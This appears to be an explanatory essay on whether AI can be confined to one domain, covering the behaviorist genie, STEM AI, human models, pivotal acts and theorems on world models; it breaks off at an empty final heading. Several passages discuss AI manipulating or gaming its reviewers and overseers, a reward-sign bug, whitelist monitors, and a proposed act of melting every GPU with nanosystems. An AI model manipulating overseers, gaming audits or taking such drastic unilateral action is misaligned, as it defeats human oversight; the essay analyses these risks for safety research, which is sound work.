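# Can an AI be confined to one domain when its task involves people and adversaries?

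## Domain confinement and the argument against it

A domain-confined AI is one whose builders restrict its knowledge, reasoning or actions to a fixed subject or a fixed set of options, such as a program that only proves theorems or only designs molecules. Confinement seems safer because a machine that understands only chemistry seems unlikely to deceive anyone. The standard objection is that such a machine would also be of little use for security, persuasion, governance or defence against a rogue AI, because these all involve people or machines that can anticipate and respond to what it does.

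The disagreement is easier to see by comparing an AI that has to design a stronger alloy with one that has to stop a thief who knows it is there. The metal has the same strength whatever the designer plans, and a recipe that works once will keep working. The thief adapts to the AI's defences. He checks where the cameras point, wears a mask if the AI gets better at recognising faces, and rings the guard pretending to be from the alarm company if the doors are too strong.

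The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the same distinction with a rock and a person. To kick a rock down a hill, you need to know its mass and the slope of the ground, and neither depends on your intentions. To kick a person down the hill, you have to hide your plan until he can no longer dodge, and then consider what he expects you to do when he hits back. He is a strategic agent, which is a person, organisation or AI that chooses its actions based on what others do or what it expects them to do. The thief is also an adaptive adversary, an opponent that observes a defence and changes its behaviour to defeat it.

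In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, compared disorder in nature to an "Augustinian" devil, which is hard to understand but cannot change its policy once understood. He compared an opponent to a "Manichaean" devil, which bluffs and switches methods when it sees that we have found it out. Wiener concluded that a physicist's career depends on her best moments, because she can fail all year and succeed once, whereas a chess player can lose a game through one careless move. An AI that is excellent but inconsistent may therefore do very well at developing alloys and badly against thieves.

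### What can be confined

Builders can restrict what a system knows, what it can do, and what it aims at. These restrictions need not go together, though people often speak of "narrow AI" as if they did.

An AI system's knowledge may include a world model, a representation that predicts how an environment will change after each possible action. It may also include a human model, which is any representation that lets the system predict what people will think, approve or do. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant use the term for anything from a predictor of yes-or-no approval to an imitation of human thinking.

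A system may need broad knowledge to do a narrow task. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of machine translation. To translate any text well, a system needs knowledge of human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects, yet it only turns one string of text into another. It is just as easy to build a system that has little knowledge but can have large effects. A ten-line script that deletes every file older than a year could do enormous damage if it had administrator's rights over a hospital network.

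Aims are harder to confine. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that the goal of playing the best possible chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A goal that concerns only chess can therefore lead to actions in any domain. A stopping point keeps an aim small. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, describes tasks as orders that a bounded amount of effort can complete. It adds that further effort on a finished task must not keep raising its score. "Paint one car pink" can meet that condition, unlike "Make the world's cars as pink as possible."

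Recent papers on AI agents draw similar distinctions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades an agent's generality, the range of roles and tasks it can handle, separately from the complexity of its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness as distinct ingredients of agency, so a designer could limit one without limiting the others. These three correspond only roughly to knowledge, action and aim, since intelligence includes reasoning ability as well as knowledge of facts.

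The argument against domain confinement is about knowledge and reasoning, so the success of an AI confined only in its actions is not evidence against it. Suppose a chatbot has read most of the internet but may only answer questions about tax. If it handles awkward taxpayers well, that is no counterexample, because its knowledge of people is as broad as anyone's.

### The argument

Much of the argument against domain confinement comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In September 2021 he debated it in writing with Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. The debate centered on what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a deed large enough to stop anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everybody. Yudkowsky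 conceded that if a machine-readable proof of one hard theorem would save the world, a fairly shallow system that learned patterns of proof through self-play might produce it. Building that system, he said, would then become the obvious thing to work on.

However, he knew of no such act. Even science is harder to confine than theorem proving, because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and perhaps plan experiments, and because people have to understand and judge the results. An AI that only studied data it had played no part in collecting would be somewhat safer than one that ran experiments, but he could see no pivotal act that it could perform, and he thought safety was not enough without that ability.

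That is a general complaint about weak tools. For tasks that involve people and adversaries there is a more specific argument, with four premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the other three:

1. Success at the task depends on what other agents do.
2. Those agents choose what they do in response to the system.
3. Their means can come from any field, including the deception of people.
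4. So the system must be able to reason about any field.

Premise 1 is true of catching a thief but false of a fair amount of the work that supports it, such as developing the steel for a safe door, which is an ordinary alloy problem. Whether the argument applies to an AI working on security therefore depends on which part of the work the AI is to do.

Premise 2 fails when the other agents cannot see the system or have no reason to adjust to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a firm in a perfectly competitive market can treat its rivals as passive features of the environment, and how a monopolist with many small customers only has to find the most profitable price and quantity. Neither firm has to outguess anyone, even with thousands of strategic agents in the market. Secrecy can have the same effect for a while. A hidden camera works on thieves who do not know about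 it, but it stops working some time after prosecutors first show its footage at a trial, as thieves learn that it exists.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* supports premise 3 by listing ways to win a real game of chess. A player can choose a move that exploits the opponent's blind spots, bribe him with candy, drug him, shoot him, switch the pieces when he looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. Most of these methods lie outside chess. Winning by such means is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody can list in advance the kinds of facts and moves that may decide success. A companion entry, *Rich domain*, ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than Go played strictly by the rules.

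Both entries, however, are about what a superintelligence might do, and the opponent in premise 3 may be a burglar, who can lie to a guard but cannot invent new physics. Also, not every connection between two things can be used. A pebble thrown on Earth tugs on the Moon, as Arbital concedes, but it seems that even a very clever AI could not do anything with that. The premise is therefore strong when the opponent is a rogue superintelligence and considerably weaker when the opponents are ordinary criminals, who use many methods, most of them familiar.

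The weakest step in the argument is the one to premise 4. An attack could come from any field, but it does not follow that the defender must understand every field. For example, a vault with a time lock stays shut until nine in the morning whether the thief has bribed the manager, charmed her or kidnapped her children, even though nothing about these methods is built into the lock.

Ngo raised a different doubt, about how much reasoning the job takes. He thought an AI could have a limited ability to reason about causing effects in the world. He imagined an agent that runs experiments well for some hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it for longer. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the underlying facilities. He said that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be nearly as hard as making millions.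 Neither persuaded the other, and the question is partly empirical.

A separate worry, which would apply even without thieves, is that builders could not keep a capable system narrow even if they tried. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a car-driving AI trained only on red cars, which will be very close to driving blue ones too. Ngo partly agreed. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan, he accepted that as planning ability rises, it becomes increasingly unnatural for a system to plan about everything except people. He disagreed about timing, and expected that the exception might hold for systems somewhat better than humans, long enough for them to do useful work.

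### Four possible escapes

Someone who accepts that the opponent is clever and adaptive can still try to avoid premise 4. There are four ways to do it:

- Fix the opponent's options, by turning the task into a closed game, a contest in which the players, allowed moves and payoffs are all fixed in advance, as they are for poker programs.
- Guarantee against all options, by offering a worst-case guarantee, a promise that holds whatever an opponent does, within stated limits on what it can do.
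- Recognise the traces an opponent leaves, by means of an anomaly detector, a program that flags activity that differs from a learned picture of normal activity.
- Leave the open-ended part to people, and give the AI only the part with a fixed subject.

A puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much it can help to limit a problem to a fixed set of options. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks give the second a 10% chance of killing him, and cobras give the third a 20% chance. A pursuer with a gun waits at one bridge and will certainly shoot him if he picks it. He can't solve the problem by guessing where she will wait, because she can also work out any good reason for picking a bridge.

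The way out is to choose at random with the right odds. Let the fugitive take the bridges with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. He wants the pursuer to gain nothing by preferring one bridge to another, which requires

p₁ × 1 = p₂ × 0.9 = p₃ × 0.8.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, they come to about 30%, 33% and 37%, with the cobras as the most likely choice. He then survives about 59.5% of the time wherever she waits, and no other plan guarantees him more. Premises 1 and 2 are both true here, and a pocket calculator can do the reasoning without a human model of her.

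But the puzzle works only because it rules out swimming, wading and boats, and gives the pursuer one gun and one place to stand. If she could hire a friend to watch a second bridge, the 59.5% figure would no longer hold. Yudkowsky makes the same point about chess in *Logical game*. Chess is a narrow problem only if we pretend that the universe contains nothing but the board and two players, and that the rules are its laws of physics. An AI that relies on fixed options therefore needs something outside itself, such as a referee or a wall, to keep them fixed.

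A worst-case guarantee is more ambitious because it is meant to cover moves that nobody has thought of. To give one, engineers need a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, and under which assumptions. They often also use a verifier, a program that checks whether a given object, such as a proof or a piece of code, meets the specification. The hard part is then writing the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a foolproof statement of unacceptable behaviour could require listing exponentially many cases. This is a serious problem for a rule like "do no harm", but much less so for "this program never writes outside its own memory".

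Anomaly detection requires less knowledge, because the program has to model only normal activity at the bank, not theft. Its weakness comes from premise 2, since a thief who knows about the detector can behave like an ordinary customer.

### The project and the component

Leaving the open-ended part to people exposes an ambiguity in the four premises. "The system must reason about any field" could refer to the whole project, including its staff, advisers and software, or to the AI component alone. Only the second reading counts against domain-confined AI. A police force has to understand bombers, but it can still use a program confined to chemistry to identify explosives.

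Kumar and Garrabrant see the appeal of keeping human models out of an AI system, because a system that predicts people accurately is close to one that manipulates them. Proposals such as the behaviorist genie and STEM AI have the same rationale. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is not obvious how to use such an AI well, and that somebody has to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to people. They say humans could do this alone or with help from other systems that do not model people. Drexler likewise suggests dividing broad tasks among components with restricted competence, but grants that some tasks, such as translation, may need broad knowledge in one component.

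In a discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky defended an AI that carries out short-term orders and leaves long-range forecasting to its users. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this as a composite system in which humans supply an ability the early AI lacks, especially the ability to reason about other humans. Yudkowsky agreed with that description for early systems. Christiano still thought the design was a bad tradeoff because it needs a human in every medium- or long-term decision. If people must consult further AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems also need human decisions, the human effort could grow exponentially.

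His objection is strongest where speed matters. A planner who spends a year on a new bus network can consult people at every step, but there is no time for that when defending a computer network against an AI that changes its attack every second. People would have to finish their share of the defense work beforehand, in the form of rules or guarantees.

### What is lost if the argument is right

If only broad systems can do the most valuable defensive work, a developer who builds only narrow AI can't do that work and may leave it to someone less careful. This loss is greatest in Yudkowsky's scenario. He expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors would have AI this powerful, and one of them would have to act before the rest caught up. His usual example of an action on the required scale is using nanomachines to melt every GPU, the type of chip used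 to train AI. Yet he still wanted to limit what the AI knows. He hoped that an AI that engineers nanosystems would be enough, and considered modelling human psychology "in tremendous detail" even more dangerous.

Ngo doubts that the world needs a single act of this kind. He told Filan that highly capable AI would itself lead governments to take the risk seriously, and that they might then impose controls like the monitoring of uranium enrichment. He also hoped that AI would help with alignment research, some of which is mathematical. Filan objected that a system doing such research has to know something about humanity, at least enough to tell safety research from research into making the AI blue. If Ngo is right, narrow tools can contribute more, though perhaps not to alignment research, where he was most hopeful.

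Breadth may also help defenders less than the argument assumes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers a rogue AI that secretly prepares a contagious, lethal virus and then releases it. Friendly superintelligent systems might find a vaccine candidate quickly, but clinical trials and industrial production could still take months or years, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime. A defending AI that understood people as well as it understood proteins would face the same delays.

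## Two proposals for AI that does not model people

One way to keep an AI from deceiving people is to stop it from forming detailed models of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is allowed to represent minds only in ways its builders have approved. "STEM AI", which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger analysed in 2020, learns only from problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Both leave the open-ended part of a task to people, so their value depends on how much an AI can contribute without understanding the people involved.

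### The behaviorist genie

In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that can understand physical objects and technology extremely well but can model minds only with a whitelisted class of models. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of limited orders. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour when scientists looked down on talk of inner mental life. Yudkowsky does not say what the whitelisted class would contain. It might include a table of how many people cross a bridge each hour, and exclude any model that could predict which of the bridge's engineers is most susceptible to flattery.

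Yudkowsky hopes this restriction would reduce four dangers. An AI with a good model of its programmers could deceive or manipulate them. An AI that models a person in enough detail might create a conscious being inside the model and mistreat it, which he calls mindcrime. An AI that understands minds, including its own, could find ways to make itself more intelligent. And an AI that models hostile superintelligences far away in the universe might act on what it expects them to threaten or offer. He thinks an AI without any of these abilities could still do enough engineering for some kinds of pivotal act.

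He considers two kinds of design. In one, the AI may rewrite its own code, and an internal detector notices when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and sends it to the whitelisted models. Its builders might need all of the following:

- a test that certifies computations as not being persons, with no loopholes, and that still passes enough harmless computations for the AI to think about the world
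- a similar test for every subprogram and every change the AI makes to itself
- a class of human models that clearly are not conscious, and a reliable way to notice every time the AI tries to model a human
- a way to notice attempts to model distant civilisations
- a way to make these exclusions survive when the AI rewrites itself

Detecting every attempt to model a human is hard, because it includes models of anything that humans partly affect. An AI that predicts how fast a bridge will rust needs to know how much salt the road crews spread in winter, which depends on budgets, forecasts and how much the crews fear being blamed for an accident. A whitelisted model could use the average of past winters, which would be good enough until the council changed its policy, perhaps because of the AI's own report on rust. Aliens are easier to exclude because nobody has observed any, so leaving them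 out should not affect the rest of the AI's model of the world.

The alternative is a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI, or KANSI. Its builders know which algorithm and which class of models each part of it uses, and they give it little ability to model people. If human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI may study it, they can never approve the manipulation of programmers. Yudkowsky thinks this might solve most of the problem, provided that the AI never bypasses the whitelist, even by accident. But the monitors would need to be very vigilant. He imagines an AI that tries to open a new human-modelling domain every second. If each request took a minute to check, sixty people would have to be on duty at once.

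Either design would leave most of the other problems of building a safe genie unsolved, including corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky also concedes that the restriction on modeling people would block several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people want, which matters even when its orders are limited.

In a comment on the same Arbital entry, Paul Christiano said he thought the idea was too improbable to be worth attention until researchers run out of urgent things to think about. He said it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would happen only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI failed and either a well-coordinated group took over the world or the world itself became well coordinated. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argued that if builders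 can control an AI only while it does not think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

This doubt about safety is a strong objection to relying on an AI's ignorance of people as the main protection. An AI that would manipulate its programmers if it knew how is already pursuing something they do not want it to have, and it might get it by exploiting a hardware flaw instead. The doubt matters less to someone who expects to build a mostly safe AI but to make a mistake along the way. Kumar and Garrabrant's case for avoiding human models is largely about such mistakes.

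### Audits and bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. The developers test it in a sandbox on invented city data, and then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the developers should trust it with the real city depends on whether it models people. If it does not, its designs probably look good because they are good. If it does, it may have learned what reviewers like, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. They compare it to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that her marks become a worse measure of what she knows as they improve.

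The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so an approved design has a 69% chance of being good. Now suppose the AI knows the reviewers well enough to get half of its bad designs past them. They still approve 18 good designs but now approve 40 bad ones, so the chance falls to 31%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

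Leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely. If developers adjust the AI each time reviewers reject a flawed design, the process gradually favours versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker because it acts only once per round of debugging, not throughout the AI's search for a design.

They argue that a bug does more harm when the AI's behaviour depends on knowledge of what people want. Their toy example is an objective with the wrong plus or minus sign. OpenAI made this mistake in 2019 while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change reversed the reward, along with a second term, which kept the text fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers slept. A puzzle-solver with a reversed objective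 might be useless or even dangerous, but it would not be aiming for what people hate, because it would have no information about that.

A bug could also lead an AI to use its model of people to manipulate them. If the model is good, the AI can infer which mistakes its overseers will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its behaviour. Outsiders can also influence an AI that cares about human values by threatening the things it cares about.

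The transit example shows how hard it is to follow this advice, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit. A transit system serves people, so even specifying the task without modelling them seems hard. An AI could make a lot of progress using travel times and reliability, but a new line changes where people live and whether they drive, and somebody has to predict those changes. Even abstract tasks reveal some information about people. A set of puzzles, for example, contains clues about its designers, especially if they adapted the puzzles to represent a human problem. Modelling humans may also be the best way to do many jobs well. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans very well or not at all.

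### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers how to train an AI that does not model humans at all. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a model, to make sure that the AI is not modeling anything outside those subjects. He judges each of his eleven proposals on four criteria.

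| Criterion | What it asks | Verdict on STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like a model that really pursued its training objective? | Probably not. The best possible problem-solver would tend to pursue things like resources and so come into conflict with people. |
| Inner alignment | Does training produce a model that pursues this objective and not some other one? | Unclear. Keeping the model's attention inside the sandbox is not enough. |
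| Training competitiveness | Can a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its lead? | It depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. |
| Performance competitiveness | Could the finished AI do what people want advanced AI for? | Perhaps one of the biggest sticking points, unless people mainly want things like cures for major illnesses. |

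The proposal could still work despite the poor verdict on outer alignment, because training might keep the model from becoming an optimiser that seeks power. Hubinger thinks this could be much easier if the model doesn't represent humans, since a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

A sandboxed model that considers only chemistry could still create another model that considers other things. For instance, if it were asked to predict a chemical plant's output, it might train a small program on the plant's records, and that program could learn the habits of the night-shift workers. Hubinger sees two remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or they could allow only "myopic" searches, which judge an output by a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences.

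The most serious limitation of STEM AI is that it cannot help align the next advanced AI, which may be the main reason developers want the first one. It is the only one of the eleven proposals with this limitation. Its safety comes from not thinking about humans, so it cannot think about how to align AIs with them. Hubinger warns that it could leave the world more vulnerable by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be safe. Developers could use it to work on inventions that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), but he is unsure whether this is possible or would help.

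He also describes a more hopeful outcome, in which discoveries in a field like nanotechnology give the AI's owners a decisive advantage that they use to align other kinds of AI. But the owners would have to gain and keep that advantage while rivals and governments reacted, and STEM AI could not help them predict those reactions.

### Plans that people have to devise

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, made a similar point about AI without human models in general. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, he disagreed with the main point of Kumar and Garrabrant's post, though he did not dispute their reasoning. Shah argued that an AI needs a lot of information about what people want, because they want very specific behaviour from it. If the AI understands all that information, he argued, it has a human model even if nobody meant to give it one.

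In a longer comment he measured this information in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining possible behaviours. Twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of about a million. A rule such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits and leaves the AI with an enormous number of useless or harmful options. Some safety measures, such as sealing an AI inside a box, appear to work without human models. Shah's explanation was that supporters of these measures claim only that they make an AI safe, and that making it useful would bring the human models back.

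He then considered when research on such AI would matter. If AI with human models is more useful, people will build it unless something stops them. Strong global coordination might do so, but otherwise the research matters mainly if one group gets far ahead and uses an AI without human models to perform a pivotal act. This AI could not consider how society would respond to its actions, so the group would have to rely on plans made by humans, helped by a few narrow "superpowers" such as a powerful new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, but admitted he had no strong argument beyond intuition.

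He accepts that the AI can stay ignorant of people, as long as someone else in the project understands them. The people in the project would then have to handle the strategy without the AI's help, perhaps against opponents whose own AI is unrestricted. They would be in a much worse position than police who use a chemistry program to identify explosives, because the police already know how to deal with bombers, while nobody has experience of a pivotal act.

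Garrabrant and Shah returned to the subject in a recorded conversation in 2021. By then Garrabrant wanted to avoid human models mainly because doing so would make an AI easier to oversee. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics at a superintelligent level from one thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that thinks about humans for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them, so he thought it would be safer to forbid all thinking about humans.

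Garrabrant argued that developers might be able to train an AI for STEM work without human models, that this might be substantially safer, and that it might be enough to save the world. He thought the last was unlikely, but likely enough to deserve attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three claims. He put more hope in methods like iterated amplification, which trains an AI to imitate people who break hard questions into easier ones with the AI's help. He thought such a plan was more than a hundred times as likely to work as Garrabrant's.

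Shah first said that what an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task and hardly at all on who trains it. Garrabrant replied that trainers who judge an AI's reasoning as well as its answers will pass on information about themselves. Shah accepted this for physics, where he guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information the AI gets about people by ten, though he said he had made up that number. For sales or marketing, he thought it would add about 1%. A physics AI could therefore learn a good deal about people from its supervisors, even if physics taught it nothing about them.

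Shah mostly accepted that STEM AI would be safer while systems are only somewhat smarter than people, because an AI that knows little about people cannot easily trick them. He was much more afraid of it at far higher levels of intelligence, because an AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to find out about the outside world and could then learn about humans very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the method forever.

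Neither of them had a convincing story about how physics alone could save the world. Garrabrant mentioned turning Jupiter into a supercomputer and running copies of human minds on it, but he called the plan silly. Ben Pace, a listener, suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 would have had great strategic opportunities. Shah thought it would be hard to use them unless the inventor was already a big power. Another listener, Donald Hobson, could not see how to take over the world that way without massive collateral damage.

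### Nanosystems in the open world

In his 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky did name a kind of technology, nanosystems, which are molecular-scale machines. He called engineering them "lethally dangerous, but still less dangerous" than asking an AI to solve alignment, which would need the detailed human models he wanted to avoid. He expected that the first workable alignment method, if there ever is one, would be 98% getting the AI not to think about dangerous topics that the job does not need, and 2% getting it to think about a dangerous topic without producing a strategy that kills everyone. This extends the idea behind the behaviorist genie from minds to every unnecessary subject.

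But an AI that knows only engineering might not be enough even for Yudkowsky's standard example, in which nanosystems melt every GPU. He pointed out that the nanosystems would have to operate in the open world, with all its complicated details, and that this would require "tons and tons of alignment work". He used the example only to show how powerful a pivotal act has to be, and said he had a more manageable act in mind, which he did not name.

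Some of the complicated details involve how people would react. The owners of data centres would hide or shield their chips once they understood what was happening. The AI designing the machines could ignore this if the machines finished in an hour, because nobody would have time to respond. Over a year, though, these adversaries would adapt, and somebody would have to anticipate what they would do.

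Ngo instead imagined an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do, and perhaps understands nothing else, or only a range of other sciences. He argued that evolution did very little to adapt human brains for science and rather more to adapt them for things like taking over a tribe, so it should be significantly easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

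Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought Ngo underestimated how much the two abilities have in common. He argued that humans prove theorems by reusing reasoning that served them for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans, so an AI that learns to prove theorems may develop reasoning that also works for those other tasks. He thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

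The argument continued in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, which includes Shah's summary of the debate with comments from Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky compared wanting systems that are weak enough to be safe but can still do world-saving work to wanting "nonwet water". Ngo asked Shah not to describe his position as being about narrow AI, because he meant any system without enough intelligence and agency to destroy the world, including a very knowledgeable one that only answers questions. Much of Ngo's optimism therefore does not depend on confining an AI's knowledge.

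### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI can now do mathematics well beyond the level of these examples, but developers did not get its most famous result by confining it to mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He used an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of joint work, in which Alpöge steered the search and Claude proposed and developed arguments.

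Another of the year's results came from the same kind of system. In 1946 Paul Erdős posed a problem in geometry, and for almost eighty years mathematicians believed its best solutions look roughly like square grids. An OpenAI model found a family of constructions that do better. Webtekno's *OpenAI, 80 Yıllık Matematik Problemini Çözdüğünü İddia Ediyor*, a Turkish news report, describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one designed only for mathematics. In December 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The system behind this result is harder to classify, because IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* attributes the work only to an internal OpenAI model.

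Some AI systems are specialised. DeepMind built AlphaGeometry purely for geometry, and Storyboard18's *AI thinks like a mathematician! OpenAI model solves olympiad problems* (2025) contrasts it with an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025. OpenAI said it had not trained that model specifically for the olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

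This counts against STEM AI on Hubinger's criterion of training competitiveness. Language models learn from human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant had warned that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to acquire human models than one trained in a program-generated virtual world. Shah guessed in 2021 that learning to reason from humans would usually be much easier than discovering how to do it from scratch, and so would probably be the best approach. So far he seems to be right. The results do not rule out that a confined system could have found the same proofs with the same computing power, but a developer who insisted on one would give up the method known to work. Christiano doubted that anyone would accept such a loss.

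The Riemann proof also weakens the argument from audits, at least for mathematics. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step within a day, using several proof-checkers. They also used separate tools to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement. No human fully understands the argument yet, but nobody has to worry that Claude wrote it to please the reviewers, because a proof-checker's result doesn't depend on human approval. Where a verifier like this exists, developers can have both an independent audit and an AI that knows about people. The transit planners have no such verifier, so the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described remains just as serious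 for them.

On pivotal acts, Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would be extremely interested if proving theorems could save the world. The Riemann Hypothesis, one of the hardest theorems, now has a proof, but this has not made the world safer. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction. He expects the methods to generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. If so, an AI with no model of humans could still speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, much as Hubinger feared.

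Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Models might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The more likely explanation is that developers can test a model against a proof-checker millions of times, whereas a wedding happens once and its guests can be unpredictable. Ignorance of people is less convincing as an explanation, since a language model is trained on accounts of more weddings than any planner has attended.

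## What theorems say about the need to model other agents

Economists and computer scientists have proved several theorems about what an agent must know about its surroundings, including other agents, to do well. One from 2025 seems to support the argument against domain confinement, because it shows that any agent competent at enough long tasks must have learned a world model. But game theorists have shown that even perfectly rational players often cannot learn to predict one another, and that a player with no model of its opponent can still sometimes do reasonably well.

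### Competence at many goals requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one into it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an intelligent agent can react to what it senses without representing the world internally, because the world is its own best model.

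The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with some probability. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The proof also assumes that the agent always sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

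A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out the steps of a repair or to find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest list. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard on every goal up to depth n.

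Anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate of each P. The error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

At depth 11 the agent might know very little, since an estimate of 0.26 for an even chance would be within the bound. At depth 101 it must know the probability fairly well. The third row shows that an agent can be bad at its job and still need an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In the last row the error is small in absolute terms but almost five times the probability itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events. This is a significant gap for security because burglaries are rare on any given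 night.

The proof shows how to estimate probabilities in an agent's environment from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30% of the time and then swings shut, and an observer wants to estimate that figure. She tells the robot to push the door ten times and aim for one of two outcomes, either at most r openings or more than r. The robot must first turn left or right to show which it has chosen. When r is 2, it should bet on more than two openings, which will happen 62% of the time. When r is 3, it should bet on at most three, which will happen 65% of the time. A perfect robot therefore changes its bet when r reaches 3, and the observer concludes that about three pushes in ten succeed. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might change its bet at 2, so her estimate from its behaviour is less precise.

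Richens and colleagues also tested agents that do not meet the theorem's conditions, training them in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

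Richens and colleagues think the older "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) proves far less than its reputation suggests, which is that it proves much the same thing. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a good controller follows a fixed rule, and Conant and Ashby count that rule as a model of the system. But the rule could be to do the same thing in every state, which requires no knowledge of the system.

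### When people are part of the environment

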